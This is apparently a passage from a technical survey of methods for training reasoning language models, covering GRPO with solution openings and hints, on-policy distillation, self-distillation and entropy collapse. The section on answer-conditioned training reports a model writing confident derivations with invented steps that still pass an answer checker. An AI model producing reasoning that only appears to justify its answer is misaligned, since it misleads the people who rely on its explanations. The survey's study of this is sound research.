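Plain GRPO also raised pass@1 substantially, from 0.6% to 13.6%, although the paper presents these as problems on which standard reinforcement learning largely fails. The openings added only 2 points more. They mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all, as the gain of almost 10 points in pass@16 indicates.

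The starting model's pass@16 of 7.4% helps explain this. The model could reach that score even though the filter kept only problems it had failed 128 times, because many of those are problems it solves rarely rather than never. Its average success rate was 0.57%. On a problem with exactly that rate, it has a 48% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 9% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. With groups of eight, plain GRPO would sample a correct answer to such a problem in about one visit out of 22, which is enough to start learning. The experiment is weaker evidence about problems with an acceptance rate of 0.0001.

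### Easy problems can get in the way

Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set, in the hope that the skills would carry over, made plain GRPO worse on hard problems. Adding 256 easy problems to the 256 hard ones lowered its pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. When the mixture also included hard problems with openings, the scores were 14.3% and 14.0% respectively.

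They attribute the drop to *ray interference*, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. A policy uses the same parameters for every problem and gets most of its training signal from problems it already sometimes solves. Updates improve its performance on those problems and can hold back progress on the rest. Once the openings produce some successes on hard problems, those problems also contribute to the updates.

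A small experiment showed the effect directly, as adding one unrelated easy problem slowed learning on one hard problem. The results for a closely related easy problem are unclear, because the paper's text reports a slight speed-up but a figure caption reports a delay. Part of the drop in the larger experiment may have a simpler cause. If the number of updates stays the same, adding 1,000 easy problems means the model trains on each hard one less often.

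Easy problems still helped elsewhere. Adding 1,000 of them to plain GRPO raised the AIME score from 49.6% to 61.9%. Also adding openings for the hard problems made almost no difference on AIME but raised the HMMT score by 3.4 points.

Qu and colleagues also tried to make the policy explore more without outside help. Rewarding more random word choice made the output steadily more erratic and did not help the policy solve more problems. Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary GRPO because, like GRPO, it needs at least one success to learn from.

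### Trained with a hint, used without one

A policy that learns from hinted prompts may learn to depend on the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose the policy can choose between a shortcut that always works with the hint but never without it, and a robust method that works half the time with or without it. Training on hinted prompts favours the shortcut, so the resulting policy scores zero when used without hints.

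According to Qu and colleagues, the openings helped anyway because they let the policy learn how to finish from a promising intermediate point. Without an opening, the policy then only has to reach a similar point. Reasoning models often revisit earlier steps, so traces guided by an opening also pass through positions that the policy could reach by itself.

To test this, they told the model to continue without restating or referring to the opening. If revisiting the early steps connects guided and unguided solutions, forbidding it should weaken the transfer. Training with the new instruction improved results when the model was given the opening, but lowered pass@32 on problems presented without it. This fits the explanation, though the instruction also changed how the model wrote in general, so overlap with unguided traces may not be the only cause.

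Agrawal and colleagues instead correct for the mismatch. They sample with the hint $h$ in view but weight each token by

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the trace. A token that was likely only because of the hint gets a low weight. This is *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another.

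Applying the correction to whole responses makes the expected update equal to the one for unhinted prompts, but it also removes most of the benefit of the hint. If the acceptance rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, the average weight is $p/q$ for successes and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for failures. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.5$, the average weight is 0.002 for a success and about 2 for a failure. The true gradient of unaided accuracy is close to zero on a problem that the policy almost never solves, so an unbiased estimate of it must also average close to zero.

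In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues used a milder version that applies the ratio to each token separately. If the ratio is 0.98 for every token in a 400-token correct response, the weight for the whole response would be 0.0003, but with separate ratios each token loses only 2% of its credit. This preserves a useful signal but no longer guarantees that the update matches the unhinted objective.

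They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MATH problems that each model had failed in all 64 attempts. The table gives the pass@1, in percent, of plain GRPO, their own version of Qu and colleagues' method, and the corrected method. The new problems come from AIME, Chinese university entrance exams and a collection of olympiad problems.

| Model size | Hard training problems: plain / openings / corrected | New problems: plain / openings / corrected |
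|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0 / 6.8 / 6.2 | 27.8 / 30.3 / 31.7 |
| 3 billion | 1.0 / 6.1 / 1.3 | 23.5 / 24.0 / 25.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.8 / 2.9 / 2.5 | 17.6 / 17.9 / 19.4 |

At every model size, the correction helped on new problems but did worse than uncorrected openings on the hard training problems, as expected if it gives hinted successes less credit. In the smaller models, uncorrected openings stayed slightly ahead of plain GRPO on average pass@1, although the paper says that uncorrected methods fall below it there. Two other methods it tested did fall below. The results for the two smaller models come from single runs.

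Liao and colleagues handle the mismatch in the opposite way, by keeping the hint in the prompt during the update as well as during sampling. The update then uses the same prompt that produced the text, and they rely on the improvement carrying over to problems without hints. The policy writes a hint only when every attempt in a group fails, and the hints become more detailed over three levels until an attempt succeeds. A group is most likely to contain both successes and failures when the acceptance rate is one half, so the hints are not meant to make the problem as easy as possible.

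In a test on 4,500 very hard problems, keeping the hint in the update gave an average benchmark score of 59.2%, while deleting it without correction gave 56.5%. When Agrawal and colleagues deleted the hint without correction, training collapsed. Hints from the current policy outperformed hints written once before training by 2.9 points.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, self-hinting beat plain GRPO by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. Training with hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than plain GRPO for all three models. Liao and colleagues suspect that those hints revealed too much.

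Self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and plain GRPO did not get the extra time. A faster version, which sets the level of hint from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and gained 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. Even with hints, Llama never solved 30% of the problems during training, down from 40% without them.

### Right answers with invented reasons

If the policy is given the answer in advance, it can write something that only sounds like a derivation. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a box holds three cards that are black on both sides, one that is black on one side and red on the other, and two that are red on both. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the model has to find the probability that the other side is also red. Without help, the model answered 1. Given the correct answer, 4/5, it correctly wrote that four of the five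 red sides belong to cards that are red on both sides. But it also wrote that the box has six sides in total, when six cards have twelve, and that four cards have two red sides, when only two do.

These errors did not affect the final answer, so an answer checker accepts the explanation. The second criterion would not catch them either, because any explanation that states the answer makes the policy very likely to repeat it, even if the reasoning is bad.

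Showing the model the right answer would not solve this even if the model applied Bayes' rule perfectly, because it would still produce lucky guesses. These can far outnumber sound solutions when a problem is very hard but its answer can be guessed. A real model might do better if seeing the answer reminds it of the right method, or worse if it works backwards from the answer and fills in the missing steps to fit it.

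Direct evidence that the explanations are sound is limited. GPT-4o judged that they contained more correct steps than the model's unaided attempts, but they could still contain errors. Zhou and colleagues argue that GRPO can refine imperfect explanations, because the policy keeps sampling and learning from its own attempts. The higher scores on new problems suggest that training on the explanations helped on balance. But those scores count only final answers, so we can't tell from them whether the trained model's reasoning became less reliable.

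A hint about the method, or a short opening of a solution, carries less risk because the model still has to find the answer, so checking the answer remains a real test. Long openings bring the risk back. At the highest of their five levels of help, Agrawal and colleagues show the whole solution and ask the model to rephrase it.

A more direct remedy is to check the steps. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) did this using a larger model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, as the writer and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a tutor with access to a reference solution. When the writer's solution failed, the tutor found the last paragraph that had made progress, deleted everything after it and inserted a hint in the writer's style. The writer then continued from the hint. The tutor made hints more explicit if progress stalled and less explicit when it resumed. This produced accepted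 traces for 2,130 of 2,500 problems, 1,362 of them with at least one hint.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the spliced traces with SFT. This student scored 64.4% on AIME and averaged 1.15 out of 7 on olympiad proofs, compared with 60.6% and 0.97 for the same model trained on the writer's unedited traces. A student trained only on the 768 problems that the writer had solved unaided scored 59.9% and 1.04. Its proof score was 0.11 points below that of the student trained on spliced traces, a difference that could be due to chance.

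The experiment does not isolate the value of checking, because the spliced traces also contained hints and covered more solved problems. The tutor checked the final written solution most strictly, and had to approve it in several separate judgements without seeing the working. Splicing also made the text less natural for the writer, whose base model had a median loss of 0.38 per token on hinted traces, compared with 0.25 on unedited ones. The AIME gain depended heavily on cleaning the data afterwards. Before Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 traces, most of them damaged by automatic shortening, the student scored 61.5%, less than a point above the baseline.

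## Can a teacher grade the model's own samples instead of writing new ones?

Hints and spliced corrections still change the text the policy trains on. On-policy distillation keeps the policy's own traces, including their mistakes, and uses the teacher only to grade each token. This gives the policy guidance on its own errors and avoids exposure bias.

### How the grading works

A blog post from an AI company, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), sets out a simple version of the loop:

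1. The policy writes several traces for the bare problem.
2. The teacher processes each trace in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given each token. This is much cheaper than writing a trace, because the teacher can score all positions at once.
3. Each token gets its own advantage, the gap between the two models' log-probabilities:
$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$
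4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. The policy then writes new traces.

Averaged over the tokens that the policy might write at a position, $A_t$ equals minus the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. The loop therefore reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

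treating the text before each token as fixed.

In the remainder problem, suppose the policy has written "the remainders repeat every" and gives "13" a probability of 0.6 and "12" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.95. The policy's next token then gets an advantage of −4.1 if it is "13" and +1.2 if it is "12". With two successes in eight attempts, the original form of GRPO would give every token in the failed trace the same advantage of −0.58.

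The final answer of the failed trace may get almost no penalty. Once the model has written that the cycle has length 13, the answer 8 follows, and the teacher may also give it a high probability. Thinking Machines saw this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher's grades penalised the phrases where the model began to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong answer at the end.

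### Two directions for closing the gap

The loss above uses the *reverse* KL, which averages over what the policy writes. A developer can instead use the *forward* KL at each position, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, while still training on the policy's own traces. Suppose the next token decides whether a solution lists remainders, uses Fermat's theorem or guesses:

| | Teacher | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
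|---|---|---|---|
| "List" | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| "Fermat" | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| "Guess" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Forward KL, teacher to policy | 0 | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| Reverse KL, policy to teacher | 0 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad policy, which keeps both sound methods but guesses far too often. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy, which rarely guesses but almost never uses Fermat's theorem. A policy that could match the teacher exactly would bring both divergences to zero, so the choice between them matters when the policy is too small to match the teacher or training stops early.

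The direction of the KL divergence also affects how easily the policy learns a new method. If the policy uses the theorem once in a thousand attempts and the teacher uses it half the time, the gradient on the policy's raw score for "Fermat" is 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL. If the loss covers only tokens that the policy has sampled, even this small gradient comes only from the one trace in a thousand that contains the word. Thinking Machines therefore starts with SFT on a teacher's traces, which can introduce new tokens, and then uses reverse KL to choose among them.

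Results conflict on whether forward or reverse KL works better. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews early tests on translation, summarisation and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the least variety. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy with forward KL when a model taught itself. After 50 updates, forward KL had raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025, while reverse KL had raised it to 37.5%. That comparison covers one small model and 30 problems.

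### What it costs compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known efficiency figures come from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Thinking Machines quotes. After SFT on teachers' traces, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation, starting from the same model, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Neither figure includes the SFT stage, and the 1,800 hours cover only the student's training, so the tenfold reduction in GPU hours applies to a developer who already has a good teacher.

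Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 of the OpenThoughts examples brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts with four samples each, then brought it to 70%. The table gives the computation in units of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Teacher | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
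| First SFT stage | 60% | 85 | 38 |
| Further SFT, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 340 | 150 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Thinking Machines reports a 9- to 30-fold saving in compute. The lower figure (150 against 16.6) excludes the compute needed to write the SFT traces, as when someone has already published them. The higher figure (490 against 16.6) includes it. Both leave out the first SFT stage, which each route needs. Including that stage reduces the savings to about 3.4-fold and 4.4-fold.

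These savings are relative to more SFT. Thinking Machines did not run reinforcement learning, but took its compute figure from the Qwen3 report and estimated that it was similar to SFT on 2 million prompts. The compute in its table also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the run used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which worked slightly better. The replication confirms that on-policy distillation takes little compute, but the direct comparison with reinforcement learning is still Qwen's.

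Developers have adopted the method widely. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, list Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 as models whose training includes it. Muse Glimmer 30B's training has a similar stage, and Song and Zheng give DeepSeek-V4 as a representative example.

### Which teachers help

A student can learn less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on the same mathematics problems with different teachers. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The student did not improve at all with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model as its teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

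In the next experiment, JustRL-1.5B was the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, even though that model scored higher than the student. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model with further reinforcement learning was a good teacher for the original 1.5-billion-parameter student, so size was not the obstacle.

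Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs to reason similarly to the student and have knowledge the student lacks. They measure similarity by the overlap between the tokens each model ranks highest. They do not measure new knowledge separately, but infer it from the teacher's training history. In each of their comparisons between teachers, the better one had additional reinforcement learning, which fits their explanation but makes it hard to tell how much each condition matters.

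In a successful run, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability. Applying the loss to those tokens alone worked nearly as well as applying it to all of the student's 16 most likely tokens. On-policy distillation thus mostly shifts probability between continuations that are already likely under the policy, which is consistent with the small gradient on "Fermat" above.

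Song and Zheng describe a proof that a step towards a more accurate teacher can make the student less accurate. A made-up example shows how:

| | Policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by listing | 49% | 1% |
| Correct, by Fermat's theorem | 1% | 59% |
| Wrong | 50% | 40% |

The teacher is right 60% of the time and the policy 50%. The reverse KL penalises listing heavily because the teacher almost never does it. The policy rarely uses the theorem, so in an idealised small step, about 94% of the probability taken from listing goes to wrong attempts. Accuracy therefore falls at first, though enough training could still bring the policy to the teacher's 60%.

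SFT on the teacher's traces can reduce this mismatch before the grading starts. When Li, Zuo and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 of its teacher's responses, on-policy distillation went more smoothly and ended with higher accuracy than it did without that fine-tuning. One student received far more training than the other, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning is the best use of the extra computation. Phrasing the prompts as they were phrased in the teacher's own training also helped, and required much less computation.

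### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can be a copy of the policy that sees privileged information. Two teams published such methods within days of each other in January 2026.

Zhao and colleagues call their method *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD). The policy writes a trace given only the problem. A copy of the policy is given the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The copy supplies next-token probabilities at each position of the policy's trace, without writing a solution itself. Training moves the policy towards these probabilities by minimising the forward KL over the whole vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues keep the copy frozen at its initial weights, which made training more stable.

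*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced the other method, *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), which can use feedback from running a program. Suppose the policy writes a loop that runs one step too far, and the program stops with the message "list index out of range". SDPO gives this message to a copy of the policy, which acts as the teacher and grades the original program. The teacher should give a higher probability to the correct limit at the point where the policy wrote the wrong one. Unlike in OPSD, the teacher can change during training, for instance as a moving average of recent versions of the policy.

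Both methods need a model that can use the extra information. Zhao and colleagues point out that a problem far beyond the model's understanding stays beyond it even when the model can see the solution. SDPO also needs informative feedback, and a bare "wrong answer" gives little indication of where the program failed.

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

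| Model size | Before | SFT on reference solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, after 100 updates | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

The reference solutions lowered accuracy when used as SFT targets but raised it when used as privileged information, much as human solutions did in Qu and colleagues' experiments. OPSD has a clear advantage over GRPO only for the smallest model. The "best" columns take the highest score separately for each benchmark, so they overstate the performance of both methods. After a fixed 100 updates, OPSD was slightly behind GRPO's best scores at the two larger sizes.

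The setup was also less on-policy than its name suggests. During training, the students wrote short answers with Qwen3's thinking mode off, but the tests used thinking mode and allowed up to about 39,000 tokens, so the improvement had to carry over from one style of writing to another.

### Comparing the budgets

For each problem, OPSD used one sample of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight samples of up to 16,000 tokens each. At those limits, GRPO generates 125 times as many tokens. OPSD can use a single sample because it doesn't compare attempts with each other, and it can cut the sample short because it doesn't require a final answer.

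A token count leaves out the cost of grading. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, timed both methods on Qwen3-8B with eight H100 chips:

| Seconds per update | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the samples | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Checking the answers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Updating the policy | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Total | 11.2 | 20.6 |

OPSD's update is slower partly because the teacher has to process every trace too. That alone should not make it five times slower. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries in Qwen3.

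Robert and Qader cite these times as evidence that OPSD's use of fewer tokens does not reduce computation. But both methods in this test drew eight samples of up to 4,096 tokens, so OPSD did not use fewer tokens here. At those limits, the eight samples hold 32 times as much text to write, grade and learn from as a single sample of 1,024 tokens. The test does show that OPSD takes nearly twice as long per update when the samples are the same, but not how much computation it needs as its developers ran it. Robert and Qader themselves report that a complete run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about fifteen minutes on four H100 chips.

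Neither comparison includes the compute needed to write the reference solutions. GRPO needs only a final answer for each problem, while OPSD used worked solutions written by a stronger model. Developers who already have such solutions can leave this compute out, but others must add it, as Thinking Machines did in the higher of its two figures.

### When a grade on every token misleads

A right-or-wrong mark gives at most one bit of information about a trace of thousands of tokens. Grading every token can provide more information, but whether it works better depends on what the grades measure.

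Li, Hong and Lan derive what an ideal grade would be. Let $V(h)$ be the policy's chance of eventually succeeding after it has written the text $h$. Among successful traces only, the probability of the next token $v$ is

$$\pi^{+}(v \mid h) = \pi(v \mid h)\,\frac{V(hv)}{V(h)}.$$

Ideal training would therefore make a token more probable exactly when it raises the chance of success. Suppose the policy writes "12" with probability 0.3 and then succeeds 90% of the time, but succeeds only 5% of the time after any other number. The overall chance of success, $V(h)$, is then 0.305, and ideal training would raise the probability of "12" from 0.3 to 0.89. If the choice between "so" and "therefore" doesn't affect success, ideal training would leave the probabilities of those words unchanged.

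GRPO penalises every token in a failed trace, including harmless words like "so" as well as the real mistake. But "so" appears about equally often in successes and failures, and over many samples its rewards and penalties cancel out. A teacher's grades are much less noisy, but they measure how closely the policy resembles the teacher. If the teacher prefers "therefore" to "so", grading more samples won't average out that bias.

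Style can dominate the grades. In OPSD with Qwen3-8B, Zhao and colleagues measured KL on only ten problems and found an average of 0.79 on words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", compared with 0.06 on mathematical terms. They limited how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss at each position. Without this limit, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell during training. Some of the style words also mark places where a model reconsiders its work, so making them less likely can harm more than style.

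*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well teachers' grades agree with an ideal update for each token. According to Robert and Qader, the grades helped mainly on traces that were going wrong and were mostly noise on traces already on course. Only about half of the tokens had grades that pointed towards success, and training on those alone would have made the signal an estimated ten to fifteen times better. Developers can't yet get this improvement, because identifying the helpful tokens requires knowing how the trace turns out.

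The same measurements suggest that the best teacher depends on the policy's size. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, self-distillation gave a signal two to three times better than an outside teacher did. It did not have this advantage for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Privileged information can also be too limited to grade a long trace. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats of information, or about 0.014 per token over 500 tokens. When Li, Hong and Lan showed the teacher only the answer to AIME problems, its log-probabilities for the policy's tokens shifted by an average of 0.04. On problems with full worked solutions, the average shift was up to 0.90. A larger shift is not necessarily more useful, though, because part of it may reflect style.

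One proposed method shows the teacher a successful trace from the same group of samples. This gave 31.4% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 27.3% for self-distillation from the answer alone and 24.5% for GRPO. More than half of the grading signal fell within eight tokens of the point where the failed trace first differed from the successful one. But that point is often not where the mistake occurs. The typical failed trace diverged within its first hundred tokens, where the two may differ only in wording.

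The method also depends on mining successful traces from the model's own samples. With eight samples per problem and an acceptance rate of 0.01, only about 7% of traces fail and have a successful trace for the same problem that the teacher can use. For the rest, the teacher has only the answer.

Feedback on specific errors is a more direct solution. Robert and Qader describe experiments by Kara and Ersoy (2026) in which a critic model copied the correct steps of a trace word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Giving the teacher this critique as privileged information scored 5.3 points higher than giving it a reference solution. The teacher changed its predictions throughout the trace when it saw the reference solution, even where the policy was right, but changed them mostly at the errors when it saw the critique. This method requires another model to write the critiques.

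Grades also become less reliable late in a long trace. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut student traces of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with a trace limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. It became unstable with limits of 10,000 and 15,000, and in the longest traces the instability began at the end and spread towards the start.

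This may be why Zhao and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they raised OPSD's limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Robert and Qader also cite *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), in which self-distillation on full traces helped with tool use, where traces are short, but lowered performance in mathematics and science. OPSD's short samples reduce the compute it needs, and they may also limit grading to the part of a trace where the teacher's grades are most useful.

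## Does training on its own successes narrow how a model reasons?

A policy that learns only from its own successful traces stays close to its initial behaviour, but it can gradually stop using correct methods that are rarer or less reliable. Researchers disagree about how much this narrowing matters, partly because they measure it in different ways.

### How filtering favours one method

Suppose the policy solves remainder problems by listing remainders half the time and by Fermat's theorem half the time. Listing succeeds in 80% of attempts and the theorem in 40%. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are correct by listing and 20 by the theorem, so listing outnumbers the theorem 2:1 among the correct traces. If training makes the policy use the methods in exactly that ratio, and their success rates stay the same on each new batch of problems, the ratio doubles every round.

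Now suppose a new problem has a hundred-digit prime, so that only the theorem works, and the policy chooses its method in the same proportions as before:

| Round | Listing : theorem | Accuracy on ordinary problems | Large prime, pass@1 | Large prime, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1:1 | 60% | 20% | 97% |
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% | 13% | 90% |
| 2 | 4:1 | 72% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 8:1 | 76% | 4% | 52% |

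Training on some large-prime problems would counteract this, because listing never succeeds on them and every correct trace would use the theorem.

If both methods were equally reliable, exact filtering would leave their proportions unchanged, but a real training set holds only a few traces per problem. A method that produces 10% of the correct traces is absent from a sample of four 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). It will still appear on other problems, so it is more likely to become rarer gradually than to disappear at once.

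Reinforcement learning adds a bias of its own. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the average change in the policy's raw score $z_v$ for a token $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\,\big[A(v) - \bar{A}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(v)$ the token's advantage and $\bar{A}$ the average advantage. Take a policy that chooses one perfect method 50% of the time, another perfect method 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods have an advantage of 0.4, but the first one's score rises by $0.2\eta$ and the second's by $0.04\eta$. The common method pulls ahead although it is no better.

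In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a simplified setting with several equally good choices and one bad one. They prove that GRPO without a KL penalty ends up making the same good choice every time. For a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, they prove that a KL penalty towards the starting policy keeps the good choices in their original proportions, so even then the policy doesn't become more varied.

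### Hard problems drop out of the data

Mining can also leave some problems with few solutions in the training data. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of sampling, filtering and SFT on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Progress stopped after the third round. The correct solutions came disproportionately from easy problems, and they were shorter and more predictable than the original dataset's solutions. Ding and colleagues call this *tail narrowing* and say it worsens with each round, but the distributions they plot compare the models' solutions with the original ones, which is weaker evidence of a trend.

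Their remedy was to resample with help whenever fewer than half of the attempts at a problem were correct. The results for Llama3-8B compare this with drawing many more unaided samples. "Problems solved" refers to the training problems, and the accuracies are averages over three datasets each:

| Sampling method | Samples drawn | Problems solved | Accuracy, training datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
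|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Up to 128 on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| With the final answer shown | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| With the full solution shown | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| With a larger model's feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| With the opening of a solution shown | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% | 41.3% |

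Showing the policy the opening of a solution gave the highest accuracy, with about a quarter of the samples that brute force needed. Yet the policy solved fewer training problems with this help than with the other kinds, so accuracy depended on more than filling the gaps in the data. When given the full solution, the policy tended to skip steps in its own.

The idea of a vanishing tail comes from research on *model collapse*, in which each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one. Finite samples miss rare items, and if generated text has replaced the real text, later generations have no examples from which to relearn them. Keeping the real data prevents this. If 10% of the original texts have some feature, and the original texts always make up half of the training set, at least 5% of the training set will have that feature.

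Results on model collapse are a poor guide to what a mining loop will do, because the answer checker brings in outside information every round, whereas unfiltered copying has nothing to correct its errors. Single-attempt accuracy can therefore rise while variety falls. Ding and colleagues also restarted each round from the pretrained model and kept the same human-written problems.

### Falling entropy

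Most reinforcement learning studies track narrowing through *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v).$$

An even choice between two methods has an entropy of 0.69, and an 8:1 split has 0.35. In practice, researchers average entropy over the policy's next-token choices.

In 2025, Cui and colleagues fitted a formula linking entropy to accuracy $R$, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

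$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ estimated from the training run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and it cannot exceed $b - a$, the value at zero entropy. In a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If the formula held for that run, those steps would have used up about 65% of the improvement available. Low entropy can also slow learning itself, since *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a proof that entropy limits the size of the policy's updates.

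However, the formula doesn't always hold. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that accuracy could keep rising without a drop in entropy, and that the correlation between the two depended heavily on the task. It attributed the drop mainly to tokens with positive advantages, as the formula for $\Delta z_v$ would suggest.

One common countermeasure, used in DAPO, is to raise GRPO's upper limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one update. GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase once the new probability passes a fixed multiple of the old one, often 1.2. A token at 0.5 can then rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. A higher limit gives rare tokens more room. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), this prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. Entropy can also grow so large that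 noise overwhelms the learning signal.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only *sharpen* the model, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%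 while pass@256 steadily fell.

Low entropy explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random, until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 also helped only a little.

They also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models, but the evidence for this stronger claim is thinner. One test found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's traces, but it covered only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its own starting model however many attempts each was given, which suggests that the teacher's traces added something the starting model lacked.

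The main reply came from ProRL, an Nvidia project whose developers argued that sharpening is typical of areas where the starting model is already well trained, and that long training on other tasks can add abilities. A related Nvidia report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes about 16,000 GPU hours of training on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep entropy up, the team used a looser upper limit on probability increases and a small KL penalty. Whenever progress stalled, they reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but these are pass@1 scores, which would rise whether training sharpened existing abilities or added new ones.

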